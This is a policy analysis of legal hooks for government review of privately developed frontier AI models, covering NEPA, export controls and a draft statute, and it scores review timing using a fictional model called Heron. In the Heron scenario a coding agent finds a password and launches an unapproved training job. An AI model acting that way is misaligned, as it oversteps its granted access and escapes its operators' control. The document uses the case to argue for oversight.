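A government can require a developer to file a statement, admit an assessor or wait for approval only if a law binds the developer. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) binds only federal agencies. If a company trains a model with its own money and chips on private land, federal officials may never have to make a decision about the model, in which case NEPA requires no review.

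A review duty that binds government still needs a government nexus before it can cover privately built models. A nexus is a permit, money, a contract or another official act that connects the private activity to that duty. Legislators could look for an existing nexus at some stage of a model's development or use, or they could regulate developers directly, which wouldn't require one.

### A small federal part in a large private project

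According to *Major Federal Action*, a chapter in a legal reference work, courts decide whether a private project counts as federal mainly by asking whether the agency has "actual power to control" the project and whether the company needs federal approval before it can act. An older regulation, reproduced by Casemine, covered projects that agencies "entirely or partly" financed, assisted, regulated or approved. A single permit could therefore make a large private project subject to the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), and courts had to decide how much of the project the agency had to study.

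In *Winnebago Tribe v. Ray* (1980), a utility planned a 67-mile power line across the Missouri River. Only the river crossing, about a mile and a quarter long, needed a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers, and the Corps studied only the crossing. The tribe argued that the Corps controlled the whole line because the utility could not build it on that route without the permit. The Eighth Circuit disagreed, distinguishing the practical power to block a project from legal control over it. The court considered how much discretion the Corps had, whether the government had funded the project, and whether the overall federal role was large enough to make a private project federal. The Corps had no authority over the rest of the line and had paid for none of it, so it could limit its study to the crossing.

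The D.C. Circuit reached a similar result in *Macht v. Skinner* (1990), about a light rail line that Maryland was building around Baltimore with state money. Opponents pointed to federal grants for studying possible extensions and to a Corps permit for work in wetlands. The court held that neither made the line a federal project, because the grants had not paid for construction and the permit gave the Corps discretion over only a negligible part of the line.

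A permit for a small part of a project can justify review of the whole project if the developer can't build without it. In *Save Our Sonoran v. Flowers* (2004), the Ninth Circuit made the Army Corps of Engineers consider an entire 608-acre housing development in Arizona. The permit covered only desert streambeds, about 5 percent of the land, but they ran throughout the site and nobody could build without affecting them. An AI law that relied on a nexus would similarly need an official decision that developers can't avoid and that affects the whole model.

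Congress made such a nexus harder to find in 2023. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, the term "major federal action" no longer includes:

- a non-federal project with little or no federal funding;
- a non-federal project with little or no federal involvement, where the agency cannot control the outcome;
- loans, guarantees and other aid, if the agency lacks sufficient control over how the recipient uses the money or over the effects;
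- decisions that the agency has no discretion to refuse;
- decisions whose effects fall entirely outside the United States.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) already excluded private projects with minimal federal funding or involvement if the agency lacked sufficient control over the outcome, but neither text defines "minimal". IFP's *How the White House Can Reform NEPA* (February 2025), a think-tank proposal, suggested that federal money should count as substantial control once it reaches 25 percent of a project's financing, or alternatively 10 percent, a figure taken from a 2024 law on chip factories. The proposal would also have required officials to have real discretion. A wetlands permit would meet that requirement because officials can demand a different site or a redesign. A mineral patent, which gives a miner title to land, would not, because the government must grant it to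 anyone who meets fixed criteria.

### The July 2025 data-centre order

Five months later President Trump chose a much higher figure for data centres. Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), presumes that federal aid below 50 percent of a project's total cost does not amount to substantial federal control, so such aid would not trigger NEPA. The order covers AI data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, along with their power plants, chips and other equipment. It also tells officials to offer large projects financial support, which could include loans and grants, and to make federal land available, so the government could become more involved in data centres while reviewing fewer of them.

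For an $8 billion data centre, federal aid would reach the threshold at $800 million under a 10 percent rule, $2 billion under a 25 percent rule and $4 billion under the order's 50 percent rule. ESA, an environmental consultancy, says $3.9 billion in aid for a project of that size would not trigger NEPA. That is probably too definite, because the order creates a presumption that evidence can rebut, such as a grant agreement that lets officials approve the design. NEPA contains no percentage, so a court need not accept the one in the order.

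ESA is right that many of these projects will need NEPA review anyway, because they require a federal permit or a right of way across federal land. It expects the permitting agency to take over the lead from the funding agency, which often has a better view of the whole project. Whichever agency leads, the review will cover the building rather than the AI model.

### Official acts in a model's life

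A nexus is useful only if it occurs at the right time and the agency has legal authority to consider what the model might do. The table applies both tests to the main candidates.

| Official act | When it happens | Could the agency consider the model's risks? |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre permit | Before construction, often years before training | Hardly, because the permit concerns land, water or air |
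| Lease of federal land | Before construction | Possibly, through conditions in the lease |
| Federal loan or grant | Usually before or during construction | Only if the funding law allows such conditions |
| Time on a government supercomputer | Before training | Probably, through the terms of use |
| Chip export licence | Before the chips leave the country | Partly, through the buyer and the intended use |
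| Federal purchase of a model | Usually after training | Yes, for the version the government buys |
| Demand for information under the Defense Production Act | Whenever officials ask | Yes, but it is doubtful that they could block the model |

A data-centre permit comes early enough, but the official who issues it has no authority over the risks of the models trained there. In *Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen* (2004), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an agency need not study an effect it has no power to prevent. An official who protects wetlands can't refuse a permit because a model trained on the site might one day help someone make a weapon, so NEPA would not require a study of that danger. The *Seven County* decision makes such a study even less likely, since it lets agencies leave out the effects of projects separate in time or place.

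One permit would also cover many models. At Anthropic's recent pace of about 13 launches a year, a data centre that operated for five years could contribute to about 65 models, and the developer would not have to return to the permitting agency for any of them. The permit would not cover a model's whole development either, because a company can pre-train it at one site and do reinforcement learning at another.

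Leases and loans are more promising because the government can negotiate terms. It could, for example, require a tenant to give notice before any training run above 10^26 operations, if federal land law allowed that condition. Officials could set similar terms for government supercomputers, since they decide whose work to run. But the developers that most need review can usually pay for private land and chips. The conditions would mainly bind universities and smaller companies, and if they were strict, those that could afford to go elsewhere would do so too.

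Chip export licences have a different gap, because a company that buys chips in California to use in Texas doesn't need one. According to CSET's *Don’t Forget the Catch-All Basics*, American export controls can depend on who will receive a product and what they will use it for, even when the product is widely available. An official could therefore ask what a foreign buyer intends to train. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 advanced chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. They also report that in November the department issued a rule on Chinese developers that rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. NEPA would rarely help even with exports, because a data centre abroad may have no environmental effects in the United States.

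Federal purchasing has the opposite problem from permits. Officials can examine the model itself and refuse to buy it, but by then the developer has usually trained it, may have used it internally for months, and can sell it to everyone else. Purchasing is also a poor substitute for a review on behalf of the public because the government, as a buyer, may want fewer restrictions on the model. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) describes proposed federal contract terms that would let agencies use the AI tools they buy largely as they wish. It also reports that the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company tried to limit how officials used its technology.

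### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the best-known power that applies even when a developer has not requested anything from the government. Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) explains that President Biden's 2023 reporting rule for very large models relied on it. The government could therefore apply the Act to a private training run before it started.

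*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, 2024) puts the Defense Production Act first among the existing powers that might support oversight, ahead of export rules, emergency economic powers, funding conditions and consumer protection law. But the Institute for Law & AI, which published the memorandum, says a robust regime would almost certainly need new legislation.

The Act's purpose is one limit on its use. The Mercatus Center points out that the president's authority depends on the definition of "national defense", which covers military and energy production, "homeland security, stockpiling, space, and any directly related activity", and some work on emergencies and critical infrastructure. A model that can break into power stations' computer systems fits this definition fairly well. It is harder to argue that the definition covers every general-purpose model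 trained with more than 10^26 operations, because people use most of them for office work and programming.

The Defense Production Act also gives officials limited power to act on the information they collect. It lets the government give its own orders priority, allocate materials, support production and collect information about industry. Its main aim is to get companies to make what the country needs, so it is an awkward basis for stopping them from releasing something dangerous. A Lawfare discussion of whether a president could make vetting compulsory dismisses the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act fairly quickly, leaving the Defense Production Act as the main candidate. It also finds the question hard to answer until the administration explains how it reads the law. Bullock thought the emergency powers promising, but for oversight in general, which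 may need less authority than compulsory approval.

### Export controls on a finished model

In June 2026 the government showed it could stop a private model without a new statute, at least for a while. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign national could use that model or Mythos 5. HSF Kramer reports that this was the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models, and that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company could not tell American users from foreign ones, so it switched off both models worldwide. The department let a small group of vetted users return to Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days.

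S&P Global quotes Under Secretary Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, saying the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He said another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, carries out such assessments. This makes export control the closest thing to an existing review power. It might even apply before release. The requirement covered foreign nationals anywhere, and AI companies employ many, so a similar order on an unreleased model, read literally, could take effect when a foreign engineer first used it at work.

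Whether the power was lawful is much less clear. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) noted that the government had not published the order. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* says the order relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether the existing regulations fit. Those regulations treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, but the letter named the models themselves and did not identify any controlled information they would produce. The essay also argues that the models probably did not fall into an existing control category.

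Anthropic negotiated instead of testing these arguments in court, but one of its customers, which has employees in Canada, sued. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports the customer's claim that the Commerce Department had exceeded its statutory authority. It also warns that if models now count as controlled technology, the precedent could extend far beyond one or two developers.

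The episode probably influenced other companies, although Executive Order 14409 disclaims any licensing requirement. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) recounts that on June 26 OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 preview to a small group at the government's request. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center, which opposes the administration on much else, argues that this amounts to licensing without explicit authority from Congress. Because OpenAI agreed, the government did not have to show that it could compel the company. A review system that depends on such agreement works only while companies believe the threat, and they have little protection if officials misuse it.

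### Local permits, market access and the commerce power

Under some state environmental laws, the need for a local permit can trigger review of a private project. In *Friends of Mammoth v. Board of Supervisors* (1972), the California Supreme Court held that the state's environmental review law covered private developments that needed a permit from a public agency. Almost every large building needs local permission, so this covers far more private construction than NEPA does. For AI, though, it has the same weakness as a federal data-centre permit. A county can study a data centre's water use, noise and generators, but it has neither the staff nor an obvious legal reason to study the model. A county that needs the tax revenue may also review the project less thoroughly.

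The EU's main duties apply to developers who place a model on its market, wherever they trained it, so the EU does not need to require a permit. Control over market access gives the EU power over foreign developers that a permit to build models could not, but much less power over a model that a company uses only in its American offices.

Congress can regulate interstate and foreign commerce, and it has long used that power to control private pollution directly while leaving NEPA to govern agencies. The power is broad enough that in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court let Congress ban marijuana that patients grew at home for their own use, because such growing, taken as a whole, could affect the national market. The power much more clearly covers training a model that costs more than $100 million, on chips from other states or countries and usually for sale nationwide. Congress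 could also regulate a developer's internal use of a model if Congress reasonably thought that such use affected the national market, which seems likely when the model writes software or helps build the next product.

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act relies on this power. It applies to companies "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", whether or not they have a permit, grant or contract. Emergency orders under the Act could suspend a model's development as well as its release or internal use. In principle, the government could therefore stop a training run in a private building, which it could not do through any of the permits or purchases in the table.

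### What a direct statute still has to define

The commerce power lets Congress choose almost any trigger for review, but a direct statute has to specify that trigger, along with the threshold, the review period and the consequence. NEPA leaves some of this to the permit or grant that makes it apply, because an agency can't approve a power line until someone applies. An AI statute has no such application to start from unless it requires one.

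The FRONTIER Act covers a model only if it is "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce", and a model in its first training run may be neither. A court would probably conclude that Congress meant to include unfinished models, because the bill also defines a frontier developer as a company that has "initiated the training" of a frontier model. But courts have often read "in commerce" more narrowly than "affecting commerce", so a company that keeps its model purely internal could argue that the bill doesn't cover it. S. 5616 had a similar flaw in its reference to users in the United States. Congress could avoid the argument by covering any model whose development or use affects interstate commerce.

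"Develop" needs a definition too. The bill would bar a large developer from "develop[ing], deploy[ing], or operat[ing]" a frontier model without a current registration, but it defines only deployment. Development might begin with the plan, the purchase of data or the first day of training. A new developer would also have 90 days to register after qualifying as large. If it qualified on the day it started the illustrative 29-day run, it could finish training 61 days before the registration was due. The penalty for missing the deadline is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million for a year, while the run would cost about $139 million.

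Congress also has to decide what to do about the improvised powers. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the "exclusive means" by which any official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That might have blocked the June export controls. But the bill counts an incident as catastrophic only if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. An official who wanted to keep a model from foreign spies could still use export law by saying that the purpose was to protect an American advantage, not to prevent a disaster.

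Developers would gain published rules and a hearing, but not immediate access to a judge. A provisional order can last 45 days, and courts could hear only constitutional challenges to it until the Secretary of Commerce issued a final order. An order as short as the June controls could therefore end without a court ever deciding whether the facts supported it.

If a statute required federal approval before training or release, opponents of a data centre might argue that the approval, as a federal decision about a private project, needed an environmental study under NEPA. Congress should say whether it does. Developers might also claim that published weights are speech and that a ban on publishing them before approval violates the First Amendment. Congress's power to regulate commerce would not defeat that claim, and the U.S. Supreme Court has not decided whether weights count as speech. A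 duty to report or to secure a training cluster would be easier to defend than a ban on publishing, which is a reason to write each duty so that it stays in force if a court strikes down another.

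## What would each trigger catch in the life of one model?

If Congress can attach review to almost any event, it needs a way to compare the events. One way is to follow a single model from its first training run to the publication of its weights and see which reviews would have come in time to catch its problems. The model here, Heron, is fictional, as are its dates, costs and probabilities, but its problems resemble ones that have occurred at real companies or in researchers' tests.

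| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 1, 2027 | Pre-training starts |
| March 15 | Reinforcement learning starts |
| March 22 | Problem: a thief copies a checkpoint |
| April 26 | Staff start using Heron for coding |
| May 10 | Problem: a coding agent acts outside its permission |
| May 24 | Outside testers get access |
| July 5 | Paid release |
| August 9 | Problem: outsiders get dangerous biological help from Heron |
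| September 6 | Fine-tuning access opens |
| September 20 | Problem: a customer's version loses its safeguards |
| October 4 and November 15 | Two small updates |
| January 17, 2028 | Large update |
| March 27 | Release of weights |

The thief gets in through a former contractor's account that nobody had closed. The agent, which was supposed to repair a failing software test, finds a password and starts an unapproved training job. The biological problem exists at release, but Heron's testers miss it because they ask only single questions. Outsiders expose it with a long conversation, and the developer responds by adding a filter on its own servers. The customer in September is a clinic that fine-tunes Heron on ordinary patient letters, and its version then stops refusing dangerous requests.

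### One trigger at a time

Assume that reviewers need 10 days to inspect a training plan and cluster or a fine-tuning service, 30 days to test a new or heavily updated model, and 5 days to check a small update. Assume also that the developer can't file early, so it must wait for the full review period. The table shows the average share of harm from each problem that a single review would prevent if its trigger were the only one in the law.

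| Trigger | Stolen weights | Agent | Biological help | Lost safeguards | Reviews | Days of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 60% | 10% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Internal use | 0 | 60% | 40% | 0 | 1 | 30 |
| Paid release | 0 | 0 | 70% | 0 | 1 | 30 |
| Fine-tuning access | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60% | 1 | 10 |
| Updates | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 40 |
| Release of weights | 0 | 0 | 45% | 45% | 1 | 30 |

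A review before training has a good chance of preventing the theft, because an inspector checking the list of active accounts may notice the contractor's. Lawmakers could move this review to March 15, just before reinforcement learning, so that reviewers could also test the base model. The review would still come a week before the theft, but it would be too late to prevent one in February.

Review before internal use prevents the most harm overall. It comes before the agent's breach and ten weeks before release. But Heron changes a lot in those ten weeks, so the reviewers are less likely to find the biological problem than they would be in July.

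By July, 15 weeks have passed since the theft and eight since the agent's breach. Even if the release trigger applied when outside testers got access on May 24, review would begin two weeks after the breach.

Review at the release of weights would prevent an expected 45 percent of the harm from each of the two problems, the biological one and the clinic's. Half of the harm from each occurs before the weights come out, and reviewers have a 90 percent chance of preventing the other half by stopping the release until the developer has dealt with both problems. Their chance is that high because the developer knows about both by March 2028. Reviewers would point out, for example, that the filter on the developer's servers won't protect downloaded copies.

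Updates are the worst trigger here, causing three reviews and 40 days of waiting without preventing any harm. That result depends partly on this particular timeline. If the large update in January had created the biological problem, only the update review would have come before any harm.

### A formula for the best stage

A simple formula helps to explain these differences. The value of a review at stage s is

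q × p(s) × H(s) − c(s).

Here q is the chance that the model has a serious problem, p(s) is the chance that reviewers find it at stage s, H(s) is the harm they could still prevent, and c(s) is the loss from delay and false alarms.

Reviewers usually find more as a model nears completion, so p(s) rises. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) proposes a scheme that reflects this by limiting each assessment to the information available at its stage. Even at release, p(s) is below 100 percent because, as *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes, testing can't fully anticipate how a system will behave in complex surroundings.

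H(s) falls with time because nobody can prevent harm that has already happened. It can fall well before release if someone steals the model or uses it internally, as METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warns.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model can break into well-defended computer networks, and that this ability would cause $1 billion of harm if nobody found it. In one case, the developer seals the model off until release, so it can't harm anyone before then. In the other, staff give it internet access during internal use. The amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

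| Review | p(s) | c(s) | H(s), sealed off | Value, sealed off | H(s), internet access | Value, internet access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 5 | 1,000 | 5 | 1,000 | 5 |
| Before internal use | 50% | 20 | 1,000 | 30 | 900 | 25 |
| Before paid release | 70% | 20 | 1,000 | 50 | 500 | 15 |
| Before release of weights | 80% | 20 | 500 | 20 | 250 | 0 |

If the model is sealed off, the best time for review is just before paid release, because reviewers then know the most and no harm has occurred. If the model has internet access, half of the harm can happen before release, so the best time is before internal use, though a review at release is still worthwhile. The benefits of a review before the weights come out only just outweigh its burdens.

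Review costs the same before internal use as before release in this example, so the better choice is the one with the higher p(s) × H(s). The reviewers' chance of finding the problem rises from 50 percent before internal use to 70 percent before release. Waiting until release is therefore better unless the preventable harm falls by more than 1 − 50 ÷ 70, or 29 percent. With internet access, it falls by 44 percent, from $900 million to $500 million, so review before internal use is better.

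Unlike that choice, the decision to hold a review at all depends on q, the chance of a problem. With internet access, a review before internal use is worth its cost only if q is above 20 ÷ (0.5 × 900), or about 4.4 percent. A legislator who thinks dangerous abilities are rarer than that should want a cheaper review or a higher coverage threshold.

The formula deals with one problem at a time, and the best stage for review depends on the problem. For stolen weights, p(s) is already high before training because an inspector can see bad security, and H(s) is zero once the thief has a copy.

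### Waiting before an irreversible choice

The formula compares reviews, but it doesn't show why an irreversible step, such as publishing weights, may warrant a longer wait than one the developer can undo. The standard explanation comes from environmental economics. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs can reduce its net benefits, which generally justifies some restriction on it.

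Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, restate the argument as a choice between developing a piece of land now, which is permanent, and preserving it until more information arrives. A planner who uses today's averages and ignores what people may learn later will undervalue preservation by an amount called the quasi-option value.

Publishing weights fits this model well. Suppose Heron's developer can publish now or in six months. Publishing now brings $10 million of benefits during those six months. After that, published weights bring $100 million of benefits if they are safe, which has a 70 percent chance, and $150 million of losses if they are not. On average, the later period is worth

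0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150 = $25 million.

Publishing now is therefore worth $35 million. Waiting is worth $25 million to a developer that expects to learn nothing. If six months of tests would show for certain whether the weights were safe, the developer could wait and publish only safe weights, so waiting would be worth 0.7 × $100 million = $70 million. The quasi-option value is the difference between $70 million and $25 million, or $45 million. Publishing now is better only if it brings in more than $45 million in the first six months.

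Real tests are less reliable. If they had an 80 percent chance of revealing a danger and never raised a false alarm, the quasi-option value would fall to 0.8 × 45 = $36 million. As in the formula, the benefit of waiting depends on the reviewers' chance of finding a problem.

The option to decide later can be valuable even when going ahead looks much better on average. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, give a partly hypothetical example of a mountain habitat in Mexico, home to a wild relative of corn that might help breeders produce a perennial crop. They put the expected future benefits of developing the land at $3.1 billion and those of preserving it at less than $0.8 billion. The option was still worth $328 million, so development should have waited unless its immediate advantage exceeded that amount.

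Irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, but those benefits may still exceed the costs, so waiting is not always best. Fisher and Hanemann stress that Arrow and Fisher never claimed that people should avoid every irreversible action.

Waiting also has to produce information. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, notes that delay gains nothing if the uncertainty can't be resolved. A 90-day review in which officials spend 60 days looking for staff is therefore worth no more than a 30-day one. The value of a delay meant to give researchers time to make models safer likewise depends on what they achieve. In the economic model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), the benefit of such delays depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. In the paper's main scenario, a regulator can keep risk under a monthly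 limit without delaying any advance by more than 12 months only if research is at least 57 percent as productive as the paper assumes.

Waiting must also be safe. The OECD chapter uses the example of climate policy, where delay avoids spending that may prove unnecessary but allows more warming. Holding back a release while staff keep using the model internally has a similar drawback. Gan distinguishes the danger of operating a model from the danger of advancing to a stronger one, and points out that pausing development does not end the first. The Substack essay *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that once a misaligned AI is running a company's research, a check at public release will probably come too late. To get the benefit that Arrow and Fisher describe, lawmakers have to make the developer wait before the step that exposes people to harm, which may be internal use.

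### Learning from use

The strongest objection to waiting is that some information comes only from using the technology. Fisher and Hanemann accept that this strengthens the case for at least some development. They ask whether people could get the information another way and, if not, how much development they would need. For example, an oil company may have to drill before it knows how much oil there is, but a biologist can study a rare plant without clearing its habitat.

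AI involves both kinds of learning. Heron's developer could have found the clinic's problem in its own laboratory by fine-tuning the model on harmless data. The long conversation that exposed the biological problem would have been harder to foresee, since with many more users, someone was likely to try an approach the testers hadn't. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, concludes that when regulators learn about harms from real-world use, faster adoption is generally better because harms come to light sooner and people can respond sooner.

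That is a good argument against a long delay before a hosted release, but a poor one for publishing the weights at the same time, because the developer can learn from users while it still hosts the model. Heron's weights came out 266 days after its paid release, and both later problems appeared in that period. A review of the weights could use everything learned in those months.

Several economic models also support proceeding in steps. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that adoption should be gradual when society can learn about the risks over time. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator first choose between immediate release and a controlled experiment, then use the experiment's results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system.

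Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning both from use and from the passage of time. In their model, the company doesn't bear all the harm it causes and may know more than the regulator. The regulator gets the best worst-case result by limiting how far the company may expand the technology in each period and revising the limit as information arrives. The limit gives the company no reason to expand more slowly than it wants to, but if it does go slower, society is no worse off. The model assumes every expansion is permanent, which is true of published weights but not of hosted access. None of these models specifies how many days a review should last.

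### Combining triggers

No single trigger deals with more than two of Heron's problems. If the four problems are treated as equally serious, combinations of triggers can be compared by adding up the share of each problem's harm that they prevent. Preventing all the harm from one problem scores 1. On its own, review before internal use scores 1.0 and review before the release of weights scores 0.9. The start of training and paid release each score 0.7, fine-tuning access scores 0.6, and updates score 0.

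Simply adding these scores would exaggerate the value of two reviews that look for the same problem. If one review has a chance a of finding it and another has a chance b, and what one misses has no bearing on what the other misses, the chance that at least one finds it is

1 − (1 − a) × (1 − b).

Reviews before internal use and before release together have an 82 percent chance (1 − 0.6 × 0.3) of catching the biological problem, only 12 points more than the release review alone. If the second team repeated the first team's tests, even that gain would probably disappear.

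The table also includes a review of the developer every six months. We assume these reviews prevent 60 percent of the harm from the theft, 10 percent of the harm from the agent and 30 percent of the harm from the lost safeguards. They follow a calendar, so they don't delay any step.

| Combination | Score out of 4 | Reviews | Days of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice and inspection before training, review before paid release | 1.40 | 2 | 40 |
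| Developer reviews, short check before internal use | 1.54 | 3 of the developer, 1 of the model | 5 |
| The same, plus review before paid release | 2.24 | 3 of the developer, 2 of the model | 35 |
| Five targeted reviews | 2.86 | 5 | 85 |
| Full review at every stage | 2.92 | 8 | 150 |

Reviews at training and release work well together because inspectors examine the cluster in January and the finished model in June. Requiring only a notice before training, with no inspection, would save 10 days, but the score would fall to 0.7 because a notice wouldn't get a forgotten account closed. The regulator would still learn that Heron was coming.

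Adding internal use to that pair raises the score by 0.66, more than any other trigger would. Most of the gain, 0.54, comes from preventing the agent's breach. The other 0.12 comes from looking for the biological problem, which the release reviewers will do anyway. A five-day check of permissions and monitoring would keep the 0.54 and save 25 days of waiting.

Fine-tuning access would raise the pair's score by 0.60 for 10 days of waiting, the largest gain per day. A review before the release of weights would add 0.59 for 30 days of waiting. These three gains are so close that slightly different assumptions would change their order.

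Combining developer reviews with a short check before internal use scores higher than the pair and delays Heron by only five days. But this combination doesn't test Heron's knowledge of biology. Adding a review before paid release provides that test and raises the score by 0.70, with no overlap between the reviews.

The five targeted reviews cover the start of training, internal use (with only the short check), paid release, fine-tuning access and the release of weights. Compared with a full review at every stage, they take 65 fewer days and prevent only about 2 percent less harm. They save this time by skipping the longer internal-use review, which mostly duplicates later work, and the update reviews, which would have found nothing in this timeline. In practice, each update would still need a short set of tests to show whether it needed a full review.

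Reviewing every stage in full would extend Heron's fourteen months to almost nineteen. The developer might respond by making fewer updates, including fewer that repair safeguards, and counting the days of waiting doesn't capture that harm.

The scores also depend on treating the four problems as equally serious. If the biological problem could do ten times as much harm as each of the others, paid release would be the best single trigger, with a score of 7.0. The release of weights would score 4.95 and internal use 4.6. The developer reviews with a short check would still score only 1.54, because they would miss the biological problem.
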